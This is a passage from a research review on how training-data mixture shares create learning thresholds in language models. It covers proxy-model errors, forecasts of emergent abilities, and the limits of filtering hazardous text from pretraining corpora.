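An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A team has biographies of one million people. Each biography is 100 tokens long and contains 50 bits of random detail. The team's models store 2 bits per parameter. For a 100-million-parameter model, the web loss is 1.5 bits per token above its floor, and α is 0.283.

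One more bit of capacity then lowers that model's web loss by 0.283 × 1.5 / 200 million ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token. A bit used to store facts about a person lowers the biography loss by 1 / (1 million × 100) = 10⁻⁸. The critical share satisfies p* / (1 − p*) ≈ 0.21, so p* is about 17.5%.

| Model | Share at which learning starts | Share at which the model stores every detail |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 17.5% | 23.5% |
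| 1B | 1.09% | 1.13% |
| 10B | 0.058% | 0.058% |

The last column is higher because each stored biography takes capacity away from web text, which makes the next bit of web text more valuable. All the biographies would fill a quarter of the smallest model's capacity, so its recall rises gradually as their share of the data grows by several percentage points, with about half the details stored at a 20% share. They would fill only 2.5% of the 1-billion-parameter model's capacity, and its recall rises from none of the details to all of them over a very narrow range of shares. The theory therefore predicts the sharpest jumps for small bodies of knowledge in large models.

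With an α of 0.283 for web text, the theory predicts that the critical share falls as model size increases, with an exponent of 1.283. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.152 in their experiments with invented biographies. For a model with ten times the parameters, the critical share would be about 14 times smaller with the measured exponent and 19 times smaller with the predicted one. The exponents are close enough to support the theory, but over a hundredfold increase in model size, the critical shares calculated from them differ by a factor of 1.8.

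For real facts, the researchers tested existing language models on questions about Wikipedia subjects, using a subject's popularity as a stand-in for how often it appears in training text. The minimum popularity at which models answered correctly also fell roughly as a power of model size. The slope varied between model families, and the researchers give no exponent. Popularity is an indirect measure of frequency, and developers prepare their data differently, so one exponent was unlikely to fit every family.

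Li tested many more models. He wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The proportion of correct answers rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use (R² = 0.67 versus 0.41). A team applying the capacity argument to such a model should therefore count all its parameters.

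Li found no abrupt jump in the overall score. He explains that each model answers correctly on most facts above some frequency cut-off and on few below it. As models grow, the cut-off moves steadily through the full range of frequencies. For facts of any one frequency, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, and the average of seven such curves at different positions is nearly straight. A broad knowledge benchmark can therefore improve smoothly even if each group of equally rare facts has its own threshold.

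### What a small proxy would find

Suppose the team in the example tests a 5% share of biographies on 100-million-parameter proxies for a 1-billion-parameter target. The proxies would need a 17.5% share to learn about the people, so they learn nothing about them. They also see 5% less web text, which makes them slightly worse at everything else. The team would drop the dataset, although the target would have learned all of it from less than a quarter of the proposed share.

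Neither more seeds nor a smoother metric would correct this mistake. A regression fitted to a swarm with shares between 0% and 15% would predict no benefit from biographies at any share.

If the swarm included larger shares, a team would make the opposite mistake and choose too large a share of biographies. The proxies learn the whole set only when biographies make up 23.5% of the text, about 20 times the share that the target needs. Using this share for the target would replace much of its web text with biographies without improving recall.

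Going by the formula, shrinking the set of people along with the model would partly solve this problem. The critical share depends on N / M^(α+1), so a proxy with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the people would start to learn at a share of 2.1%, compared with 1.1% for the target. A test at 5% would therefore give the right answer. The same adjustment keeps the repetition count realistic in a proportionally smaller run, though its use here is based on the theory, not on an experiment.

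### Fewer facts or shorter wording

The critical share is proportional to both the number of people and the length of each biography. Gu and colleagues tested one remedy based on each factor, and both remedies improved recall at shares where models had learned little from the original text.

The first is to train on a random sample of the facts and keep the dataset's share the same, so that each remaining fact appears more often. In the example, the 100-million-parameter model learns nothing from biographies of a million people when they make up 10% of the training data. If the dataset keeps only a random quarter of the people, the critical share falls to 5%, and at 10% the model stores every detail about all 250,000. It learns nothing about the other 750,000, but it would not have learned about them from the full dataset either.

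The second remedy is to reword the facts compactly, so that the same number of tokens repeats each fact more often. If the team could cut each biography from 100 tokens to 25, the critical share would again fall to 5%. This remedy leaves nobody out, and by the formula the model could store the details of all one million people at a 10% share. Real gains should be smaller, because Gu and colleagues added the compact versions to the original text instead of replacing it. The model probably needs some ordinary prose to be able to use the facts in ordinary sentences.

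Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They show that when the training text contains more facts than a model can hold, the model recalls fewer than its capacity would allow. The problem is worse when some facts are far more common than others, because the common ones use up training that the rarer ones need. Talwar's summary recommends limiting the number of facts and evening out their frequencies. The paper's method selects text by training loss alone, so it doesn't require a list of the facts in the data.

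Both remedies are for models below the threshold. If the target model is large enough to learn the full set, discarding three quarters of the facts only reduces how many it learns. So a team that finds sampling helpful in its proxies has no reason to assume it will help the target.

### When common text overwrites rare skills

Small models may miss rare material because they forget it between one example and the next, as well as because their storage is limited. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that small models forget this material because training on common text changes the same parameters.

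They inserted examples of two invented tasks into the pretraining text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task gives 100 unrelated tokens a hidden order, and the model has to learn how any two of them compare. The other is modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The researchers used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and kept the other half for testing, so a model could do well on the test only by learning the rule. They varied the frequency of the examples from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches.

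Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples of them were rare in the training data. This extends the evidence from stored facts to simple rules, and shows that a small proxy model can fail to learn a skill for the same reason that it fails to learn a biography.

To separate forgetting from frequency, the researchers kept the total number of examples the same and changed their spacing. They trained some models with one example in every batch and others with 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Long gaps led to a higher loss on the task. The division of capacity alone doesn't explain this, since the model and the share of examples were the same in both cases.

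In a simpler experiment with regression tasks, narrow networks improved on a rare task just after each group of its examples, then lost nearly all the improvement before the next group. Wide networks kept enough of that improvement to build on. They had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on those tasks made only small adjustments and mostly preserved what the networks had learned about the rare one.

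The theory for these networks leads to almost the same threshold as the argument about storage. A feature's value is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature lowers that task's loss. A network with room for n features learns the n most valuable ones. A rare task therefore has to be frequent enough for its features to displace the least valuable feature that the network would otherwise learn for the common tasks. If the value of the nth most valuable common feature falls as n^(−(α+1)), then for a network with room for n features, the loss from the missing ones falls as n^(−α) and the critical frequency falls as n^(−(α+1)). The two exponents are related in the same way in the biography experiments.

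In the regression experiments, every network could learn each task on its own, so the mixture caused the failures, not a limit on what the network could represent. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may teach it more efficiently than training a larger model. They did not test models that train far longer than usual for their size, and they caution that tasks with extreme frequencies might behave differently.

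### Where the threshold may be blurred or absent

The clearest jumps come from random, isolated facts, but most useful knowledge is more connected. Unlike the invented people, real chemicals and cities appear on web pages, so what a model learns from web text also helps it with a chemistry textbook. Storing a bit of information about chemistry would lower the loss on both the web text and the textbook. The critical share should then be smaller, and any threshold may be hard to see.

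Skills and facts can also compete for a model's capacity. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that when a model's information budget is limited, the part it uses to learn general rules is unavailable for isolated facts. In their experiments, adding facts that follow from a rule did not necessarily make models better at telling true isolated facts from false ones, and more complex rules could increase the capacity a model needed. The conflict was weaker in larger models. A threshold measured with biographies and web text might therefore change if the team also added mathematics or code.

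The capacity argument assumes the model has trained long enough to make the best use of its storage. At a 0.058% share, a trillion-token run would include the example's biographies fewer than six times, which may be too few for the 10-billion-parameter model to store them. Similarly, in the experiment with 400,000 profiles, even the largest model did poorly on people it had seen four times. For short runs and rare data, the formula therefore gives a minimum share, and the share actually needed could be considerably higher.

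The timing of the examples can matter too. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. One possible reason is that very early in training, a model lacks the language skills to store a passage. The capacity formula has no term for timing, so it would give the same critical share whether the biographies were spread evenly through a run or concentrated near the end.

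The models in the controlled experiments were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters for the biographies and 4 billion for the inserted tasks. Li's results extend to 1.6 trillion parameters, but they come from finished models whose training data he did not control. His results support the claim that larger models learn rarer facts, but they don't show how abruptly a very large model would learn a particular dataset as its share increased.

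## Forecasting whether a data change would bring a sudden new ability

Suppose a developer wants to add chemistry papers to a large model's training text and needs to know whether the model could then plan a chemical synthesis. A useful forecast would be that the finished model has a 70% chance of solving more than half of a given set of synthesis problems if the papers make up 0.1% of the text, and a 5% chance without them.

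The forecast should include the ability, the data change, which side of the threshold the model will probably end up on, and how uncertain that prediction is. It also has to come early enough to act on. Before the training run, the developer can still leave the new data out, but halfway through they can only stop the run, change the data or prepare safeguards.

False alarms matter too, since a method that always predicts a new ability would never miss one. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that researchers should test a forecasting method on runs in which the ability cannot appear, and should fix its rules before seeing the results.

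A search for the best data mixture only compares mixtures with each other, so it doesn't forecast whether one of them would bring a sudden new ability. It also scores every new ability as a gain, so a mixture that gave the model a dangerous skill would look slightly better.

### A forecast from two thresholds

A team could try to measure the critical share at two small model sizes and extend the trend. In an invented example, a skill appears in a 100-million-parameter model when the relevant dataset makes up 8% of the training text, and in a 1-billion-parameter model when it makes up 2%. If the critical share falls as a power of model size, the exponent is log(8/2) / log(10) ≈ 0.6, and the critical share for a 100-billion-parameter model is about 0.125%.

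The developer plans to give the dataset a 0.1% share. The table shows what happens if the 2% threshold at 1 billion parameters is exact but the true exponent is slightly different.

| Exponent | Critical share at 10B | Critical share at 100B | Is 0.1% enough at 100B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63% | 0.2% | No |
| 0.6 | 0.50% | 0.125% | No |
| 0.7 | 0.40% | 0.08% | Yes |

The team can't tell which side of the threshold its plan falls on. The critical share at 100 million parameters would be 6.3% with an exponent of 0.5 and 10% with an exponent of 0.7. The biography experiments in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* varied the share in steps of 5 percentage points for the 70-million-parameter models. With steps that large, all three exponents could fit the same results.

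An error in the threshold at 1 billion parameters changes the forecast even more, because it affects both the starting point of the extrapolation and its slope. A threshold of 2.5% instead of 2% would raise the forecast for 100 billion parameters to 0.24%, and a threshold of 1.5% would lower it to 0.05%.

The exponent could also be well outside the range in the table. It was 1.152 for the biographies, and with that value the critical share for a model with 100 billion parameters would be 0.01%, a tenth of what the developer plans. The theory behind those experiments always gives an exponent above 1 for isolated facts. A measured exponent of 0.6 would therefore suggest that the skill is limited by something other than storage, and the team would have less reason to expect the trend to continue.

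Runs at 10 billion parameters would narrow the range. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, each run would use 1% of the target run's compute. If the critical share at that size were 0.5%, exponents from 0.5 to 0.7 would give 0.10% to 0.16% at 100 billion, and the planned share would probably fall just short. The method works better when the planned share is far from the critical share. For example, a 1% share would be enough in every case considered here.

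### Fine-tuning small models to bring an ability forward

Measuring a critical share requires small models that can learn the skill at some share. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast an ability from models that still scored at chance. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of the task) and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models. Using more examples made it appear in even weaker ones.

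They describe a model's progress by its pretraining loss L and assume that accuracy stays flat until the loss falls below a threshold E:

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the accuracy at chance, and A sets how fast accuracy rises after the threshold. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^a + C

The researchers fitted all the constants to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data, D. They then reduced D to the few examples a user might put in a prompt to predict the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

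The main experiment used saved checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models. The researchers fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and compared its forecasts with how the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models behaved. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. To see how early they could have made the forecast, they removed the best 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and fitted the formula again.

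| Task | Compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the best model in the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (academic questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The method therefore forecasts across model sizes, but over a short range. Its margin of error was also wide. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the difference between 70 billion parameters and about 325 billion was 0.15 nats.

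That forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that models trained on the same data would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta did not train a larger LLaMA 2. The experiment does show that fine-tuning also makes a harder ability appear earlier in larger models.

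The researchers also tested the method on versions 1 and 2 of OpenLLaMA, which differ only in their pretraining corpora. Using the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints of each, they correctly predicted that version 2 would start to do better than chance on MMLU at a higher loss, and so earlier in training. Both predicted thresholds were again within 0.1 nats of the actual ones.

This is the closest any of these methods comes to the forecast a developer needs, but it was tested on only one pair of corpora and one task, and guessing would get the order right half the time. The developer would also have to pretrain fairly capable models on both corpora first. Since losses on different training corpora are not comparable, Snell and colleagues measured both models' loss on C4 text. A model trained on one corpus can gain an ability at a higher C4 loss than a model trained on the other and still need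 more compute to get there, so the order of the loss thresholds doesn't show which model would gain the ability first in a real run.

The method also needs training examples for the ability. If these examples contain the same facts that the data change adds, fine-tuning could teach those facts to the models trained without the new data and hide the difference between them and the models trained with it.

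### Forecasts of when an ability will appear during training

Several researchers have tried to predict when one well-understood ability, copying earlier patterns, will appear in a training run. *Induction heads* are parts of a model that do this. If "Marie Curie" has already appeared in a passage and the model reads "Marie" again, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely. Induction heads form abruptly, early in pretraining, and seem to help models learn from examples in a prompt.

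Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple formula predicts when they form:

tokens before induction heads form ≈ 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of passages in each training batch and C is the length of a passage in tokens. With 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens. Doubling the number of passages raises this to about 1.3 billion. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

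A developer could use this formula before a run and at any size within that range. But it has no term for the content of the data, which can determine whether the ability appears at all. When the researchers chose text in which only 30% of passages repeated a pair of tokens, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not clearly change when they formed. The correlation between repetition and timing was −0.64, which was not significant with so few settings, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

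Howe studied the differences between runs with identical settings, which the formula leaves out. In 30 two-layer models trained on an artificial language, induction heads appeared after anywhere from 5,650 to 7,400 steps. Before a model can copy "Curie" after "Marie", it needs a part that attends to the previous token. Runs that formed this part earlier also tended to form the induction head earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training time. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but only 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already emerging.

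Howe then kept the forecasting rule fixed and applied it to new runs. For each run, the rule predicted a 300-step range in which induction heads would form. The range was correct in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 out of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in runs where induction heads could not form because the text had no repetition or the model had only one layer.

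The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The early sign then appeared in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Requiring a second sign, a slight improvement at copying, removed the false alarms. The fixed delay of 975 steps also stopped working when the learning rate or batch size changed. The ratio between the time of the warning and the time of the ability was more stable. Over 80 runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way to the ability's appearance. If that ratio held in a frontier model, which nobody has tested, the warning for an ability due on day 60 of a run would come between nine and ten days ahead.

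These forecasts are made during the run they are about. The rule still held after some changes to the data, but it can't be applied until the early sign appears. By then the developer has chosen the data and used most of the compute needed to reach the ability.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, links the timing more directly to the mixture. Dong took small models that could not yet copy repeated passages and added different shares of text with such passages to their training data. The ability formed in all 10 runs above a certain share and in none of the 12 runs below it. In a separate analysis of public models, a formula fitted to five models predicted when induction heads would form in six others, with a median error of about 5%. The error ranged from 4.4% to 13% depending on how Dong defined the time of formation.

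An ability can appear suddenly because it needs several parts of the model to line up at once. Having all but one of them brings almost no benefit, so performance can stay nearly flat for a long time and then improve suddenly. In Dong's formula, the parts can line up only if the relevant data exceeds a minimum share, and each missing part multiplies the expected wait.

The result covers models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and doesn't show how the minimum share changes in much larger ones. The result also depends on when the data arrives. The longer a model had trained on plain text beforehand, the longer it took to learn to copy, and after a certain point it never did, although its overall loss kept falling smoothly. A minimum share measured in a proxy trained from scratch may therefore be wrong for data the developer adds late in a run.

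### The same recipe with different seeds

Chance affects whether an ability appears, even when the data, model size and settings are fixed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

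The ability appeared when a model learned to attend to the right earlier tokens. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 parts of the model into the checkpoint saved just before the ability appeared, which restored most of the ability. The rest of the model was evidently almost ready, which is why a small change could have a large effect.

Baherwani and colleagues found that model size affected timing, but Aoyama and colleagues found no effect. Both can be right, because Aoyama and colleagues measured when attention started to shift, while Baherwani and colleagues measured when the correct answer became the model's top answer. Baherwani and colleagues also used only one question per task in their main analysis, so the exact moment they measured depends more on which question they used.

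Chance can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition, tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data, and followed each random seed across model sizes. Performance improved gradually for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. At many sizes, the runs fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, so a jump could occur just because one model landed in the unsuccessful group and the next larger one landed in the successful group.

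A team that trains one proxy per size could misestimate the critical share. If 30% of runs with a given recipe acquire an ability, three runs will all fail about a third of the time. Even ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level. A forecast for the target model should be a probability, which is usually higher for larger models than for the proxies. These studies help estimate a forecast's uncertainty, but they don't predict the effect of a data change.

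### Removing hazardous text

Some developers filter out text on subjects such as biological weapons to keep their models from learning about them, but no filter catches everything. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) finds 98% of the hazardous biology text it targets, but that more than half of what it removes at that setting is harmless. The 2% of hazardous text that the classifier misses may be too little for a small model to learn from but enough for a large one.

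Suppose hazardous text makes up 0.1% of a corpus and a filter removes 99% of that text, leaving a share of about 0.001%. Suppose also that the critical share is 0.02% for a 1-billion-parameter model and falls as model size grows, with the exponent from the biography experiments.

| Model | Critical share | Learns from unfiltered text (0.1%) | Learns from filtered text (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|---|
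| 1B | 0.02% | Yes | No |
| 10B | 0.0014% | Yes | No |
| 100B | 0.0001% | Yes | Yes |

In this hypothetical case, the filter would appear to work in tests on models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. But if the largest model trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training data would still include 100 million tokens of hazardous text.

Shilov and colleagues raise the same concern. They trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models' ability in Spanish recovered quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. However, Spanish made up about half of the original stories, so a filter that missed 1% of the Spanish stories would leave Spanish as about 1% of the remaining stories, a far larger share than in the example above.

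Experiments across model sizes have so far found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. To do as well on medical text as the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the compute when they had removed documents and less than 1/7,000 when they had removed tokens. The difference in compute grew with model size for both methods.

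Their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, so some medical text must have remained. The larger models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, did not learn enough from it to close the gap. But deliberately adding labelling errors made filtering much less effective in models of up to 521 million parameters, and the first few errors did the most harm.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range of model sizes to 5 billion parameters. They removed text on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as Lisp code. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models again widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. They separated the subjects mostly by source, such as a physics archive, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a large model learns from scattered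 text that a classifier misses.

A third set of experiments shows that the effect of a data change can fail to appear in small models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up proteins. One test measured how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein.

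For viral proteins, filtering significantly worsened the ranking only in the two largest models. The correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. Tests on models of up to 150 million parameters would have given no clear evidence that the viral data mattered for this task. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

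Large filtered models may still be unsafe even if the gap widens with scale. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.071 with filtering, compared with 0.196 without it. If document filtering slowed learning 30-fold in a run of 10²⁵ operations, the model would know as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about 3 × 10²³, nearly a third of the compute used for the larger Olmo 3 model. The trend suggests a greater slowdown at 10²⁵ operations, but nobody has measured it.

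Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if sufficiently large models can pick up a dangerous ability from the few examples that get through the filter. None of these experiments can rule this out, because they would not have revealed a threshold above 5 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering can suppress precise knowledge found in few documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without specialised knowledge.

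### What a developer could know before the run

Developers have made long-range forecasts for abilities that small models already have to some degree. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, cited by Snell and colleagues, predicted performance on such tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. For abilities at which the smaller models still perform at chance, Snell and colleagues' own method could forecast performance across about a fourfold increase in compute. For abilities that have not yet appeared, Dong describes current safety frameworks as reactive, in that developers repeatedly test models and respond to what they find.

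A developer could make a better forecast for one specific ability by training models of several sizes with different shares of the relevant text, repeating the runs with new seeds, and fine-tuning the models that still score at chance. It would help to include shares far above the planned one. If a small model learns a skill when the text makes up 30% of its training data, the text can teach that skill, and a much larger model might learn it from a tiny share. These experiments would show the developer which abilities to test for during the run, though they would not locate the threshold. If the planned share were ten times above or below every plausible threshold, the developer could also say with some confidence which side of the threshold it was on.

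A more ambitious approach would predict abilities from the loss alone. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that researchers identify the loss at which abilities such as strategic planning tend to appear, so that developers can prepare before a run reaches it. This could work for a larger model trained on the same data. It is much less promising when the data changes, because the link between loss and ability that Lourie and colleagues describe changes with the corpus, as it did between the two versions of OpenLLaMA. Developers would have to measure the thresholds again for every new corpus.

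All these methods also require someone to have thought of the ability and to know how to test for it. Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known early sign like the one for induction heads. In separate experiments, Howe tried a general signal that needed no labelled examples on small networks that suddenly learn a rule long after memorising their training data. At first the signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning. In new runs it gave false alarms, and it was mostly detecting changes Howe had made to the training procedure.

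The fine-tuning results also mean that a pretrained model can score at chance on a task and yet learn it from a few hundred examples. A forecast that an ability will be absent after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that it will be absent after later training, in the product that users receive. Roland and colleagues partly allowed for this by fine-tuning their filtered models on 512 passages from the removed subject before testing them again. Even that might not reveal what a model can do as an agent, which may depend on combining many skills. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning on a limited set of examples to be less informative in such cases.
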